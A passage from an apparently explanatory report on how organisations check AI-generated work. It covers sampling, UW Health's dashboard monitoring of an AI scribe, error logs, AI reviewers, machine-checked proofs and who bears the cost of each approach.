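Checking only a sample of the AI's output suits work where a single error does little harm or the company can recall a bad batch. It is a bad fit for decisions about individuals, where spot checks don't meet the ICO's draft test of human involvement.

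### Watching the whole system

Some problems are easier to see in totals than in any single document. The American hospital system UW Health tracks its AI scribe with dashboards and a weekly review. Wang and Wang report that the accuracy of the scribe's diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35% after a change to a note template. UW Health spotted the drop through this monitoring, redesigned the template, gave staff extra training and changed how it introduced new users to the scribe.

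Without the dashboards, a clinician who noticed a wrong code might have corrected it and moved on. Each correction would have been useful, but the template would have kept producing wrong codes, and nobody would have known that the share of wrong codes had risen from 21% to 65%.

The example also shows that monitoring needs errors that can be counted and a change large enough to detect. Diagnosis codes follow a standard, so they can be scored as right or wrong. A missing symptom can't be counted unless somebody already knows that the patient mentioned it. A weekly sample of 50 notes would reveal a drop from 79% to 35% at once, but a drop to 75% would be hard to distinguish from chance.

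Someone also has to act on what a dashboard shows. At UW Health, clinicians, data teams, managers and the vendor all had work to do, though the report covers one case at one hospital and some of its authors worked for the vendor. Wang and Wang also cite interviews with 21 experts who described a "responsibility vacuum", in which the monitoring of medical AI was fragmented and undervalued.

### Logging what colleagues catch

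Informal checkers could supply much of the information that monitoring lacks. When the senior colleague corrects the €3.2 million figure, she could click a button and choose "wrong figure" and "wrong column" from a short list. A single entry means little, but if four people in different teams report totals from the wrong column in the same month, the company can change the prompt or the layout of the sales tables, which would prevent errors that no colleague would have caught.

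A log would also make the company's records more accurate. In the earlier example of 200 drafts, 40 had a serious error, but the records showed only 5. If colleagues logged 15 of the 30 errors they caught, the records would show 18 (15 from the log and 3 from client complaints). The apparent error rate would rise from 2.5% to 9%, though the real rate was 20%. The company would still need to check a random sample of drafts, because the log can't include errors that nobody noticed.

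There seems to be no good study of such a log for AI errors in offices. The reasons people seldom report errors now, such as lack of time and fear of embarrassing a colleague, would still apply, and staff would have further reasons to resist a log:

- A manager could use it to rank teams, and the most honest team would then look the worst.
- It reveals who is good at finding errors, and those people may end up with more drafts to check.
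- If a colleague logs one error in a report, people may ask why she missed another.

A company could remove some of these reasons by leaving the sender's name out of the log and keeping the log out of performance reviews. It could also collect the information from work people already do, as a Sydney hospital did when its records team received a monthly list of pharmacists' corrections. But if the log leaves out names, the analyst won't learn about the mistake unless the senior colleague also mentions it privately.

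### Letting AI check AI

An AI reviewer can read every draft, which no expert has time to do. Suppose it reads 1,000 code changes, 50 of which have a defect. It flags 40 of the 50, along with 95 of the 950 good changes. An expert then has 135 changes to check instead of 1,000. Of the 865 unflagged changes, 10 still have a defect, or about 1 in 87.

The result is worse if the reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code, as two people can. If the reviewer flags only 20 of the 50 defects, the expert has slightly fewer changes to check (115), but 30 defects get through. This looks like an improvement to the expert, and the company would notice the missed defects only by sampling the unflagged changes.

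Using a different model may reduce the overlap, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, for example when the requirements are ambiguous or an internal document is out of date. The Amazon engineer who acted on advice from an old wiki page might have got the same advice from any model that read the page.

Who runs the check also matters. For its 2026 conference, STOC offered authors an optional AI review of their own papers before the deadline. The authors could fix real errors and ignore false alarms, so reviewers didn't have to deal with either. Once a sender has done this, the recipient gains little by running the same model again, because the remaining errors are mostly ones it misses. STOC also lets its 2027 reviewers use language models to support their judgement, but not to replace it.

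In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, tightening ordinary automated checks was the most popular remedy, at 73%. These checks take little extra effort because many projects already have them. They run the code and compare its output with the expected result. But they find only the problems someone thought to test for, so they missed the silent defects in the programming experiment.

### Proofs that a machine can check

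Formal verification goes further than testing. Someone writes, in a precise mathematical language, a property the program should have, such as never reading outside its own memory. A person or an AI model then writes a proof that the program has this property for all the inputs covered. A proof checker, a fairly simple program, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules.

Using a proof checker largely solves the problem of shared blind spots. Its result doesn't depend on how plausible the proof seems, how confident the model was, or how well the model writes. The expert also doesn't have to read the proof, however long it is.

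Proofs about software used to take experts years. AI models can now write some of them much faster, but people still have to decide whether a proof is about the right property. For example, a model might prove that a software library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is much stronger than testing a few inputs, but it doesn't show that the library calculates the right answers or is safe on larger inputs.

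A correct proof can still mislead, as the billing program that ignored refunds shows. A model could prove that the program never crashes and always adds up the charges correctly, yet every member who had received a refund would still have the wrong balance. To catch the defect, someone has to ask for a proof that a charge followed by an equal refund leaves a balance of zero. Writing that request takes the same knowledge of refunds as writing a good test, but the expert has to use it only once, and the proof then covers every case.

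A proof checker can't fully verify most office work. For example, it could confirm that €3.2 million is the exact sum of a column, but not that the column was the right one to use.

### Who bears the cost

All these responses save expert time partly by moving work or risk to someone else.

| Response | Who does or pays for the extra work | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and ownership rules | Senders, and the maintainers who enforce the rules | Honest senders whom reviewers suspect |
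| Author videos | Authors | People who understand the work but speak badly |
| Caps on submissions | Senders who have to wait | Newcomers and people with a lot of good work |
| Highlighting | The employer, which pays for the tool | Anyone harmed by an unmarked error |
| Random sampling | Assigned checkers | People who rely on unsampled drafts |
| Monitoring and logs | Data teams, managers, vendors and colleagues who log errors | Teams that report honestly |
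| AI review | The employer, and whoever sorts the warnings | Anyone harmed by an error that both models miss |
| Machine-checked proofs | Experts who choose the property | Users who think the proof covers more than it does |
| Protected checking time | The employer | People waiting for the expert's other work |

The response in the last row is the only one that gives experts more time. An employer that protects checking time puts it in the expert's schedule, takes other work away and pays for the hours. In one of the earlier examples, AI saved five analysts 150 hours in a quarter but took 72 hours of the senior colleague's time. If the company relieves her of 72 hours of other work, it still saves 78 hours. If she had been neglecting her own job to check drafts, the company was already losing those 72 hours of her other work. If she had been checking in unpaid overtime, the company now has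 to pay for those hours.

Few organisations may want to have more people sort through submissions. Doing so, by rotating the job or asking the community to help, was the least popular of the 11 remedies that Afroz and colleagues asked about. Only 34% of respondents thought their project was likely to adopt it, and the researchers rated it as high effort. A company might find it easier because it can pay people to do the work, while open-source projects depend heavily on volunteers.

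Protected time also turns informal checking into formal review, which carries more authority and more exposure to blame. The company would have to know about the 72 hours before it could protect any time, and it won't if nobody records them.

Making her a full-time checker would be a mistake. She would spend her days reading mostly correct drafts, which makes errors easier to miss, and she would stop doing the budget work that taught her what returns cost. Sharing the 72 hours among three or four experienced people would let each of them keep doing the job that makes them good at checking.
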